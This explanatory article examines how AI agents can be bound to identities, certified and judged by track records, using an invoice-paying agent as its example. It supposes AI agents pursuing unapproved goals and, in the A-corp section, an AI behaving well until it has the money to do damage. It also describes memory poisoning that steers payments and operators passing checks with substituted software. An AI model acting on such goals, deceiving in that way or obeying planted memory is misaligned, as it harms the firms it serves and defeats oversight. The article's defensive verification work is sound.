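# Certificates and reputation for AI agents: binding test results to an identity and combining them with a track record

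## Why an AI agent must show that it can be trusted

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and controlling software that let it take actions, such as sending an email, changing a database or moving money. Some agents work only for the person or company that set them up. Others offer their services to strangers, who have two kinds of evidence for judging an agent: a certificate, which is a signed statement that the agent passed a particular test, and a track record, which is evidence of how it behaved in earlier work.

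People and firms have long used licences, diplomas, brand names and customer ratings to show that they can be trusted. Much of what economists have learned about these applies to agents too, but an agent's identity is less stable than a person's. A plumber who passed an exam last year is the same plumber today, whereas the company behind an agent can replace its language model overnight and keep the agent's name.

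### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an agent that a firm has never dealt with offers to pay the firm's supplier invoices. It would read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order and send the money from the firm's bank account.

The language model does the reading and comparing. The instructions set out which invoices need a second check, the tools connect the model to the accounts and the bank, and the memory holds suppliers' account numbers from earlier months. The controlling software passes the model's decisions to the tools and blocks any payment above a limit. A change to any of these parts can change which payments the agent makes.

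The operator is the small software company that runs the agent and can change all of it. The firm is the counterparty, which must decide whether to deal with the agent (a counterparty may also be a private person or another agent). A testing laboratory that signs a certificate for the agent and answers for its contents is the issuer. The operator probably runs many copies at once, and each running copy, with its own user, memory and history, is an instance. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) single out the instance in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* because two copies of the same agent can serve different users and behave differently, and may therefore deserve different treatment.

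The example needs some numbers, all of them invented:

- One task is one invoice. A serious error is a payment to the wrong account, of the wrong amount, or against a forged invoice.
- A reliable agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its tasks.
- An unreliable agent makes one in 1% of its tasks.
- Half of the agents on offer are reliable.

Suppose a reliable agent gets about one invoice in a thousand badly wrong, and an unreliable agent about ten. If the two kinds are about equally common, a firm that picks an agent at random should expect five or six serious errors per thousand invoices. An agent of either kind will most likely make no serious error on a typical day, when it handles a few dozen invoices, so the firm learns almost nothing about an agent's reliability by watching it for a day. This example assumes that there are only two kinds of agent and that errors on different invoices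 are independent, but real agents vary more than that, and their errors tend to cluster on the same awkward inputs.

### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

The firm cannot see beforehand which sort of agent it is getting. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, and the standard example is the used-car market. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) imagined owners whose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price *p*. At any price up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, all owners will sell, but the average car is worth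 only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car is sold at any price.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that open networks of AI agents have the same structure. Two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, let an agent publish a description of its skills so that other software can use them. The description covers what to send and what form of answer to expect, but has no field for how often the answer is right, what evidence supports the claim, or when to recheck it. A careful operator and a careless one therefore publish the same advertisement, though the careful one has higher costs. In the invoice example, if half of the reliable agents left the market because they could not charge more, the reliable share would fall from a half to a third, and the average rate of serious errors would rise from 0.55% to 0.70%. Mittal argues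 by analogy and reports no new measurements, so the paper gives a reason to expect this decline but no evidence that it has begun.

The analogy is also imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas an operator may never have measured its agent's error rate. Asking the agent doesn't help, since language models judge their own competence poorly. Mittal's central worry is fluent, well-formed answers that are false, given without any sign of doubt or intent to deceive. The invoice firm can therefore end up with a bad agent even if nobody lied to it, because an honest operator who has measured nothing makes the same confident claim as a dishonest one who has measured the error rate.

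The firm also cannot fully monitor what happens after it signs up. The operator might switch to a cheaper model or drop a checking step that slows the agent down. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment until the real supplier complains. Economists use the term moral hazard for this problem, in which one side's conduct affects another side that cannot observe it.

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, puts both problems into one small game. A buyer pays an unknown seller $15 in advance for something worth $25 to the buyer. Shipping costs the seller $5. Honest sellers ship. Opportunistic ones ship only if it pays, and in a single sale it does not. The buyer gains $10 from an honest seller and loses $15 to an opportunistic one, so buying makes sense only if the probability *p* that the seller is honest satisfies

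$$10p - 15(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 0.6.$$

If the same buyer and seller will meet again a month later, an opportunistic seller who cheats at once gets $15 and loses the customer. One who ships first gets $10 now and can get $15 by cheating next month. That is the better plan if the seller values a dollar next month at least a third as much as a dollar today. The prospect of future business therefore keeps even the opportunist honest for a while. It also makes buyers more willing to take the risk, and a very patient buyer will do so once about 43% of sellers are honest.

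Software agents respond to incentives of this kind too, at least in simulation. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) built an artificial labour market in which language-model agents choose each round between bidding for jobs and training to get better at them. Everyone can see an agent's reputation, but not its skill. The agents trained less when jobs paid a flat fee than when pay depended on the quality of the work. The market is simplified, and training in it mostly means raising a number, so this is evidence about how agents reason about incentives more than about how a deployed invoice agent would behave.

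### What a certificate and a track record can each do

A certificate mainly helps with hidden quality. The test happens before the firm commits, and one careful evaluation by an issuer can serve many counterparties who could not each afford their own. The certificate restrains later conduct only weakly, through the chance that the issuer will withdraw it.

A track record helps partly with both problems. Akerlof noticed this about brand names, which indicate quality and also let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. How much each effect contributes is harder to say, and economists have drawn opposite conclusions from one natural experiment. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, which some had used to punish complaints. Buyers could then rate more honestly, and service improved. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*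 (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) followed about 15,000 eBay users, found no rise in the number of sellers leaving, and concluded that the remaining sellers had started to behave better. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) examined all transactions in eBay's electronics category and attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers quitting or losing market share.

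Hui and colleagues have the stronger argument. They point out that Klein's team drew its sample a year before the change, so it consisted of established sellers, who seldom quit. They also rightly count bad sellers who lose sales but keep their accounts open, since a seller who cheats half as many people does half the harm. When they applied their method to the Klein data, bad sellers' lost share still accounted for 48% to 58% of the gain. They call the method a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the exact split deserves little weight, but a better reputation system plausibly worked through both channels.

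Both channels depend on the record staying with whoever earned it. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, another study of eBay, presents a model in which sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and may come back under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, since one party may be able to run several at once if new identities are easy to create.

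### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues divide the job of attaching evidence to agents into three parts.

**Identity binding** links an agent, or its actions, to a person or organisation that the law recognises. Somebody authenticates the person or organisation, and somebody then ties that identity to the agent. Number plates do this for cars. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a reason such as a lawsuit. For the invoice firm, binding means that somebody is accountable for a lost payment. It does not show whether the agent is any good, since an identifiable company can still run a terrible agent.

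**Certification** provides claims about the agent itself: which tools it can reach, how much it may do without human approval, how it handles confidential data and how it performed on a test. Chan and colleagues include the means to make, check and withdraw such claims. They also require that the counterparty be able to verify both that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Even an accurate certificate may not identify anyone the firm can sue.

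An **agent ID** is at minimum a unique identifier for one instance, and it can also carry other information, such as the certificates and the bound identity. The identifier lets several counterparties recognise that they have dealt with the same instance, and it lets an investigator trace helper agents back to the agent that created them. The firm can't learn from the identifier alone who stands behind the agent or how well the agent works, and a thief can steal it.

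In the invoice example, the firm needs the agent to have an ID, a certificate and a bound operator. If the agent has an ID and a good certificate but no bound operator, it can misdirect €40,000 and leave the firm without recourse. If it has an ID and a bound operator but no certificate, the firm knows whom to sue but has no idea how likely it is to have to. If it has a known operator and a sound certificate but no ID, the firm cannot tell whether the laboratory tested this agent or a better one from the same company.

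Standards bodies have also begun to separate the question of who is acting from whether that actor will behave. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* describes a new focus group at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, that takes this approach. The group planned its first meeting for November 2026.

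### Hashes and signatures

Attaching claims to agents relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards for both.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest. According to NIST, any change to the file will almost certainly give a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest. If a laboratory records the digest of the invoice agent's instructions on the day of the test, anyone who later obtains the instructions can recompute the digest to check whether even a comma has changed, but not whether the change matters.

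A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a certificate, the laboratory computes the certificate's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The firm receives the certificate and the signature, computes the digest again, and uses the laboratory's public key to check that the signature matches the digest. Only the holder of the private key could have produced a signature that passes this check.

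According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the firm that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody altered it afterwards. If the operator changes "0.5% errors" to "0.05% errors", the check fails. The firm can also show the signature to a court, and the laboratory will struggle to deny having signed.

All of this depends on the laboratory keeping its private key secret and on the firm having the right public key. Even then, the signature is evidence only of the certificate's origin, because a careless laboratory can sign a false result and the check will still succeed. The signature also doesn't show that the certificate belongs to the software that is about to pay the invoices.

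### How evidence moves the odds

The firm starts with even odds that an agent is reliable, because half of the agents on offer are. For each piece of evidence, it should multiply its current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is reliable than if it is not.

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{unreliable})}$$

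Suppose the firm lets the agent pay one invoice and the agent makes a serious error. A reliable agent makes such an error with probability 0.001 and an unreliable one with probability 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds that the agent is reliable fall from 1:1 to 1:10, and the probability falls from 50% to about 9%.

If the agent pays that invoice correctly instead, the ratio is 0.999 divided by 0.99, or about 1.009, and the probability rises from 50% to 50.2%. After one serious error, the agent would need about 255 correct payments in a row to bring the firm back to even odds.

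The same rule applies to certificates. The firm needs to know how often reliable agents pass the test and how often unreliable ones do. A test that both always pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, however hard it looks. A certificate that any agent could copy from another also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because reliable and unreliable agents would be equally able to show it, and the firm's odds would stay at 1 to 1.

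## What counts as the same agent

The invoice firm needs to know exactly what a certificate or track record applies to before relying on it. An agent's name can refer to several things, which change at different times.

### Five things an identifier can pick out

One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The table lists them with the other candidates.

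| What the identifier picks out | In the invoice example | Evidence that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The language model, which many other products also use | The developer's test results for the model |
| Full configuration | The model with the operator's instructions, tools, settings and controlling software | A certificate from a test of the whole agent |
| Running instance | The copy that paid one firm's invoices last Tuesday | Logs, errors and complaints from that copy |
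| Persistent agent with memory | The long-lived agent that still knows the suppliers' account numbers after a restart | A track record covering many months |
| Operator | The software company | Its legal liability, any money it has deposited, and its record across all its agents |

A firm makes a mistake when it uses evidence about one row to judge another. A model's high score on an accounting exam is little evidence of how an agent will perform if its operator connected it badly to the bank. Likewise, if one instance misdirects a payment because of a false entry in its own memory, the other copies may still work correctly.

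Evidence about an agent's past behaviour predicts its performance only while the parts that produced that behaviour are still in place. To discourage bad conduct, the evidence must still be tied to the party who would face the consequences. A certificate mainly predicts, while a track record does both. Replacing the agent's parts can therefore invalidate its certificate, but its track record still discourages bad conduct if the same party remains accountable.

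### Five changes to the invoice agent

**The provider updates the model.** The operator may not have requested the update or even noticed it. The old certificate should stop counting, even though the new model may well be better, because the laboratory has not tested it. The track record still counts in part. Ten thousand payments under the old model predict the new error rate only as far as the two models behave alike, but the operator still has the same customers to lose.

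**The operator edits the instructions.** If the operator raises the amount above which an invoice needs a second check from €1,000 to €10,000, a forged invoice for €8,000 would skip that check, so the certificate should lapse because the configuration has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake also changes the configuration, though probably not the payments. A strict rule that voids the certificate after every edit is easy to apply, but an operator that improves its agent weekly will hardly ever hold a valid one. A looser rule requires the issuer to state in advance which edits are harmless. The strict rule is the better default for an agent that moves money, since changing a few words can redirect a lot of it. The old track record is still evidence about the operator, especially about how its earlier edits turned out.

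**The operator makes a thousand copies.** The certificate should count for every copy that starts with the configuration and memory that the laboratory tested. The earlier record carries over for the same reason, and it now grows much faster. If each copy pays 30 invoices a day, the thousand pay 30,000, with about 30 serious errors if the agent is reliable and 300 if it is not. A single copy would need almost three years to produce as much evidence. The errors will cluster, though, because a forgery that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Once the copies have served different customers, their memories differ, so the firm also needs the log of the particular copy it is dealing with.

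**A hostile customer fills the memory.** Suppose an agent keeps one memory for all its customers, and one of them sends it hundreds of messages stating that a certain bank account has passed every check. The weights, instructions and tools are unchanged and their digests still match, but the certificate should stop counting, because the laboratory tested the agent with a clean memory, and what the agent remembers can steer a payment just as its instructions can. The certificate may still count if the laboratory included hostile text in its tests, or if the controlling software keeps the memory away from the choice of account. The earlier record also loses most of its predictive value, but the operator is still responsible for it and for having left the memory open. If the operator restores a clean copy of the memory, the certificate can count again.

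If an operator sells an agent's identifier and the buyer puts it on different software, neither the certificate nor the track record should count. If the buyer takes over the software and memory unchanged, both still predict the agent's performance until the buyer alters something. But the record no longer shows that the operator has much to lose by misbehaving, because the buyer may have bought a reputation the seller built over years in order to commit one large fraud. As evidence that the operator has a reason to behave well, the record should restart from zero after the sale, unless the buyer brings a reputation of its own.

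### An agent that outlives its model

Someone who has used a personal agent for years will probably regard it as the same agent after its model has changed. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, give rules under which it is. They define the persistent agent at time *t* as

$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t).$$

Here *I* is a record of who the agent is, including its name, relationships and values. *M* is its private memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body": the code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs it, the computer and the chat service are all replaceable. A move to a new model leaves the agent the same if the versions *v* of the three parts satisfy

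$$v_I(t+1)=v_I(t), \qquad v_M(t)\preceq v_M(t+1), \qquad v_B(t+1)=v_B(t).$$

The middle condition requires the new memory to continue the old one in a way an auditor could trace. The memory may grow, but nobody may silently reset it.

Under these rules, a model update leaves the invoice agent unchanged, while the edit to its instructions produces a new version of its body, still in the same line of descent. The firm has reason to treat the model update as the bigger change, since a new model can affect every payment and the edit only some of them. Zhao and Zhao use continuity for an administrative purpose, to settle who may carry on the agent's unfinished work, and they state that it does not establish equal behaviour. The poisoned memory also passes their test, because it extends the old memory, and they warn that continuity does not make every remembered goal safe.

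Under their rule, two copies of an agent have the same memories and identifier, but at most one may hold the authority to continue as the agent. The operator must lock out the old copy before starting a new one. This is useful to the firm because otherwise both copies of an invoice agent might pay the same bill.

Zhao and Zhao tried this on a working agent. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. The digests of its identity record and memory, the version of its body and 22 old task numbers all stayed the same. They also moved test agents between Codex and another system, Muse, in five supervised round trips. The agents finished their task at the first attempt in all five, and in five comparison runs without a move. The tasks were sums over three ledger entries, so the trials showed that an agent's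 records survive a move but gave very little evidence about whether it works equally well afterwards.

### A persona that disappears unnoticed

An agent can also accidentally lose part of its configuration while keeping its name, memory and conversation. This happened in February 2026 to Paul, a personal agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and received periodic automated checks, called heartbeats. After a series of heartbeats, Paul's user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent replied that it could not send messages there and referred to Paul as somebody else.

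*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the failure to the controlling software. When a session began, the software put Paul's persona into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). When the session resumed, it left the persona out but kept the earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro first suspected the repeated heartbeats, but none of 46 attempts with the persona in place reproduced the failure, including a word-for-word replay.

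Fraile Navarro then compared sessions that received the persona at every turn with those that received it only at the start. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human greeted the agent. Of the 40 sessions that received the persona only once, 37 failed: the agent answered with the heartbeat's code word, denied that it was on the chat channel, or treated Paul as a third party. None of the 20 sessions that received it at every turn failed. One heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and more heartbeats did not make it more likely. In 20 sessions, a human conversation with many references to the persona replaced the heartbeats, and none failed even without the persona in the system prompt.

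Some of the failures did not show in ordinary conversation. When the greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents without the persona replied normally but called themselves Claude when asked directly. In another test, 18 agents had returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them. None of them identified itself as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents that had kept the persona. Some replies mentioned both names, and when Fraile Navarro recoded them by which name the agent claimed as its own, the counts identifying as Paul became 1 of 18 and 17 of 17.

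The study covers one model and one kind of controlling software, and what an agent calls itself may have little to do with how well it works. More important for the invoice firm, the missing text contained working instructions as well as the persona. If an invoice agent lost its rule about second checks in this way, its name, memory and chat history would all look right. A familiar conversation is therefore poor evidence that the tested configuration is still running. Zhao and Zhao address one part of this failure with a rule that the name of a model or program must not overwrite the agent's recorded identity, but they did not test the rule with conflicting names.

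### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, draw the boundary around goals instead. They ask whom the law should hold responsible when a crowd of cooperating agents does harm. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can act on the agents themselves. Their argument for thick identity, and for a way to create it, has six premises:

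1. Liability for humans is not enough. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision.
2. Agents make decisions that no human approved, in pursuit of goals that match neither the developer's nor the user's exactly.
3. A system that pursues goals changes course when costs change, so legal penalties can influence it whether or not it is conscious.
4. A penalty works only if it falls on the entity whose goals led to the act.
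5. Weights, instances and conversations do not reliably mark out such entities. Agents copy themselves, form swarms with other companies' models, exchange their parts and vanish, and nobody can simply read their goals from the weights.
6. Whatever its goals, an agent needs resources, above all computing power.

They illustrate the fourth premise with identical twins. If Betty misbehaves and the court always punishes Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing only one of them will not work. A thousand copies of the invoice agent could therefore count as one agent or a thousand, depending on whether they share their goals. Zhao and Zhao instead treat whichever copy holds the authority as the sole continuation, regardless of the copies' goals.

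Arbel and colleagues conclude that property should determine which AIs count as the same agent. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, with human owners and AI managers. It would own assets and act only through a cryptographic key. AIs that hold the key would share it only with others whose goals they trust, since they could lose the assets by making a mistake. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money, and each surviving A-corp would come to behave like a single agent.

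The third premise is the weakest. Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that they treat software as human, and reply that their argument needs only its behaviour, not its feelings. But an agent that works around obstacles within a task may still ignore a fine that arrives months later. They offer an online simulation in which models respond to changed payoffs, but this simulation has the same limits as the artificial labour market of Chiu and colleagues. An invoice agent that starts each job afresh may have no long-term plan for a fine to disrupt. The fine would then affect only its owner, and thin identity would have been enough.

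Bankruptcy also sorts agents only after somebody has lost money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, so a firm that lost €40,000 to an A-corp with €5,000 would recover at most €5,000, unless a court made the owners pay the rest, as courts sometimes do when a company has too little capital. Arbel and colleagues concede that owners could take the assets out as dividends and close the A-corp, which would leave its AI managers with nothing to protect.

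Others may object that an AI could behave well until it had enough money to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns, and that an AI with a lawful way to gain resources has less reason to go rogue. This reply depends on courts being able to act before the AI spends the money.

Even if the proposal worked, it would not tell the invoice firm whether to accept a certificate, because two agents can have the same goals and differ tenfold in their error rates. An A-corp, like any company, also continues to exist after all its parts have changed. It could hold a debt or a record of unpaid claims for decades, but a test result attached to it would soon describe software it no longer uses.

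### Who answers for the agent

Identity binding gives a firm somebody to sue. A registry number or domain name alone does not, because the registry may have no information about who runs the agent, and a domain name shows only that somebody controls the domain.

The Agent Name Service, a proposed standard for naming and checking agents, builds on domain names. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intends to launch the service. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft that expires on 15 October 2026, describes the design. An operator registers a domain name and a version number. A registration authority asks the operator to prove control of the domain, issues certificates for the domain and the version, and records the registration in a public log that allows additions but not deletions. The certificates are evidence of identity but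 not of a test result.

Courtney and colleagues illustrate the weakness of domain names with a payment agent told to send $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtains a valid certificate for it. The certificate is correct, since the fraudster does control the domain, but the money goes to the wrong party. An operator can connect its agent to a particular company by adding its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, but the minimum registration doesn't require one. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the specifications are still drafts, and each application must set its own rules for what another agent may do.

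The service requires a new version for any change to the software, and GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry that revokes the old version's certificate immediately. But the log records only the version the operator declared, and an operator that hasn't noticed its provider's model update won't declare it. Proving which software is running requires other methods. Reputation can build up under the domain name across all versions. This works better for evidence about the operator than for evidence about the agent's error rate.

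If the identifier passes to a new owner, the registration authority must revoke the old registration. It can detect a sale by repeating the domain control test, monitoring the domain's public registration data, or noticing that a different operator is registering a new version. These methods would not reliably detect the purchase of the whole company that owns the domain, because the registered owner stays the same. The firm could still sue that company, but the people who earned its reputation may have left.

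Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported in July that there was no shared way to prove who owns an agent or is accountable for it. The article describes DNSid, a proposal from the company Innovation Labs that would also tie each agent to an existing domain name.

Governments are also planning identity systems for AI agents. Estonia intends to assign agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The article also cites a South China Morning Post report that China has announced a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, with a single framework for managing their identities. States already keep registers of people and companies, so they are well placed to link each agent to someone who answers for it. It is unclear from the short article whether either plan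 requires that link.

### The cost to privacy

If every agent carried its owner's name, each shop, clinic or newspaper that dealt with the agent would learn who had sent it. Whoever controlled a central register of agents could follow much of a person's life. Some people who have done nothing wrong have good reasons to keep such dealings private.

One reply is to let a trusted intermediary hold the name, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card. The shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank knows the cardholder and reveals the name only when legally compelled. Arbel and colleagues' own proposal would give less privacy than a card, because they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and to record changes of ownership publicly. A shop that knew an A-corp's number could then look up the owner. To match a card's privacy, the register would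 have to withhold owners' names from anyone without a legal claim to them.

Another reply is to disclose only what the counterparty needs to know. Biometric Update describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets an online service request proof of a particular claim, such as a person's age, membership of an organisation or authority to sign. The invoice firm might ask only for proof that a registered company authorised the agent and that an intermediary can name the company if money goes missing.

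Neither reply solves the problem that a constant identifier lets counterparties who share records link all of an agent's dealings, even without knowing any name. The owner could use a different identifier with each counterparty, but that would also split the track record. The invoice agent's operator loses little by being identifiable, since it presumably advertises under its own name, but a private person whose agent books medical appointments could lose a great deal. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a lighter version of their scheme could cover only high-risk fields, but healthcare is one of their examples, so the patient would still have to rely on the intermediary's discretion.

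## Tying a test result to one agent

In April 2025 Meta launched a language model called Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. Meta released a different version to the public. On 8 April LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to win people's votes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

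LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the ranked version gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the released version below several older models, and a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd. According to Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version for the top of the ranking, and that the released version had no such tuning.

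The score of 1417 was genuine, but it belonged to other software. To prevent this, the issuer of a certificate must record exactly what it tested and sign the result together with that record, so that nobody can attach the result to something else. The counterparty then needs evidence that the agent now answering matches the record. LMArena's listing identified the tested version by name. A digest of that version's weights would have let anyone who downloaded Maverick discover the mismatch, though LMArena would have needed the weights from Meta to compute the digest.

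Most published test results lack such a record. Developers usually report them in a model card, a document that also describes a model's training data and intended use. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one the card describes.

### Issuing and checking a certificate

A laboratory that certifies the invoice agent should begin with a configuration manifest, which is a signed list of the agent's parts. It would contain:

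- the model's name and version, with a digest of the weights if the laboratory can obtain them
- digests of the instructions and the controlling software
- the name, version and digest of each tool, and what each tool may do
- the settings, such as the payment limit and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words
- a digest of the memory with which the agent starts.

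The laboratory puts the manifest's entries in a fixed order and removes stray spaces, because differences in order or spacing would change the digest. It then computes one digest for the whole manifest. The laboratory should also install the agent itself from the listed parts. Otherwise a dishonest operator could submit one list and connect a better agent for the test.

After the test, the laboratory writes a certificate containing the manifest's digest, the name and version of the test suite, the result, the issue and expiry dates, and the agent's public key. It signs the certificate with its own private key. The agent's private key stays with the operator.

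When the agent offers to work for the firm, the firm's software goes through six steps:

1. It sends the agent a new random number. The agent signs the number with its private key and returns it with the certificate and the manifest.
2. It checks the agent's signature with the public key in the certificate. Someone who has merely copied the certificate cannot sign the number, and a recording of an earlier exchange contains the wrong number.
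3. It checks the laboratory's signature, and whether the laboratory is one that the firm trusts.
4. It computes the manifest's digest and compares it with the digest in the certificate.
5. It checks the expiry date.
6. It asks the laboratory whether it has revoked the certificate.

An operator can pass all six steps with the wrong agent. The manifest is only a file, so the operator can send the old one, sign with the right key and run a cheaper model. The firm has then confirmed the record and the signature, but it has no evidence that the agent now running is the one that was tested.

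### A published example

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a signed test result for an agent. The example uses a decentralized identifier (DID), which a party creates from its own key pair rather than getting it from a central registrar. Xu and colleagues record these identifiers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

| Field | Value in the example | What it tells the counterparty |
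|---|---|---|
| id | A DID | Which identifier the score belongs to |
| ratingSystem and ratingVersion | AgentBench v0.2, v0.2.1 | The test suite and its version |
| ratingValue and bestRating | 0.785 out of 1.000 | The overall score |
| dimensionScores | 0.82, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.89 | Scores for planning, tool use, operating a computer and lateral thinking, which average 0.785 |
| reportUrl | A web address | Where to find the full report |
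| datasetHash | A digest | Which test data the issuer used |

The digest fixes the test questions, but the example contains no digest of the agent that answered them. The score belongs to whoever holds the key, so the operator could change the model, instructions and tools and still present the score of 0.785.

Before signing, the issuer checks the model by sending the agent a new prompt and looking for a watermark in the answer. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text that anyone can detect. The check works only if the model watermarks its text, and it shows which model answered on that day.

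*AgentDID*, by Xu and colleagues, adds two checks when agents meet. The first requires the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a digest within a time limit. The second has both sides compare digests of their conversation so far. These checks can reveal that an agent is offline or has lost track of the conversation, but any competent model with tools to look up the date and compute digests could pass them. The paper's security proof does not rule this out, because it defines readiness by the agent's visible behaviour.

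In trials with up to 50 pairs of agents at once, the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, including about 6.5 for authentication. Registering an identifier would have cost an estimated $0.88. A firm that checks a new agent once could easily accept this delay and cost. The listed steps include checking a certificate's expiry date but not whether it has been revoked, so a firm that followed them exactly would accept a revoked certificate until it expired.

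### Binding the tools and the owner

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) centers its design on the digest missing from the *AgentDID* example. It addresses agents that acquire tools while they work. For example, an agent certified to write and test code might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and most existing systems would still accept its certificate.

Zhou's certificate therefore contains a digest $H^{\text{cert}}$ of the complete list of tools, with the version, code digest and permissions of each. When the agent asks for access at time *t*, the verifier computes the digest $H(t)$ of its current list and grants access only if

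$$H(t) = H^{\text{cert}}.$$

Any change to the agent's tools stops it until a person or organisation approves the new list. Verification takes 97 microseconds in the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds in a second version, which lets an agent prove selected facts about its certificate without revealing all its tools. Its operator may want to hide them from competitors.

This certificate also names the model, its version and its provider, but it has no place for a test result. It would stop the invoice agent from gaining a second way to send money without the firm noticing, but the firm would not learn how well the agent uses the one it already has. The firm needs a single signed document that contains both the score from one design and the digest from the other.

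*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adapts the certificate format that websites use. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force has not adopted the draft, which expires on 26 January 2027.

The draft adds fields for the agent's owner, the platform that manages it, a trust level from 0 to 4, the actions it may take, and how far it may delegate work to other agents. The invoice agent would need at least level 3, which covers payments. But the certificate's issuer need only check that the names of the permitted actions are well formed, not that the actions suit the agent. The new fields include neither a test result nor a digest of the configuration. Software that does not recognise the new fields will still accept the certificate, so an older payment system might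 ignore the agent's limits.

Sharif identifies each agent by a SPIFFE ID, a kind of name that cloud systems give to running programs. Otsuka and colleagues observe that this ID does not guarantee what the program will do next.

### Showing which software is running

A model digest in a certificate is of little use unless someone compares it with the running model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier identity scheme for lacking this comparison, calling its model digest "inert metadata". Several methods attempt the comparison, and the resources they need vary widely.

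**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run software in a sealed area, often called an enclave, whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. The chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. This signed evidence is an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to cover both the test and the later work:

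1. The auditor loads the test into the enclave and the model's provider loads the model, each in encrypted form, so that neither sees the other's secrets.
2. The enclave computes digests of the model and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the digests to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer wants to use the model, the provider loads it into a new enclave, which compares the model's digest with the logged one and stops if they differ.
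4. The enclave returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, its test result, the question and the answer.

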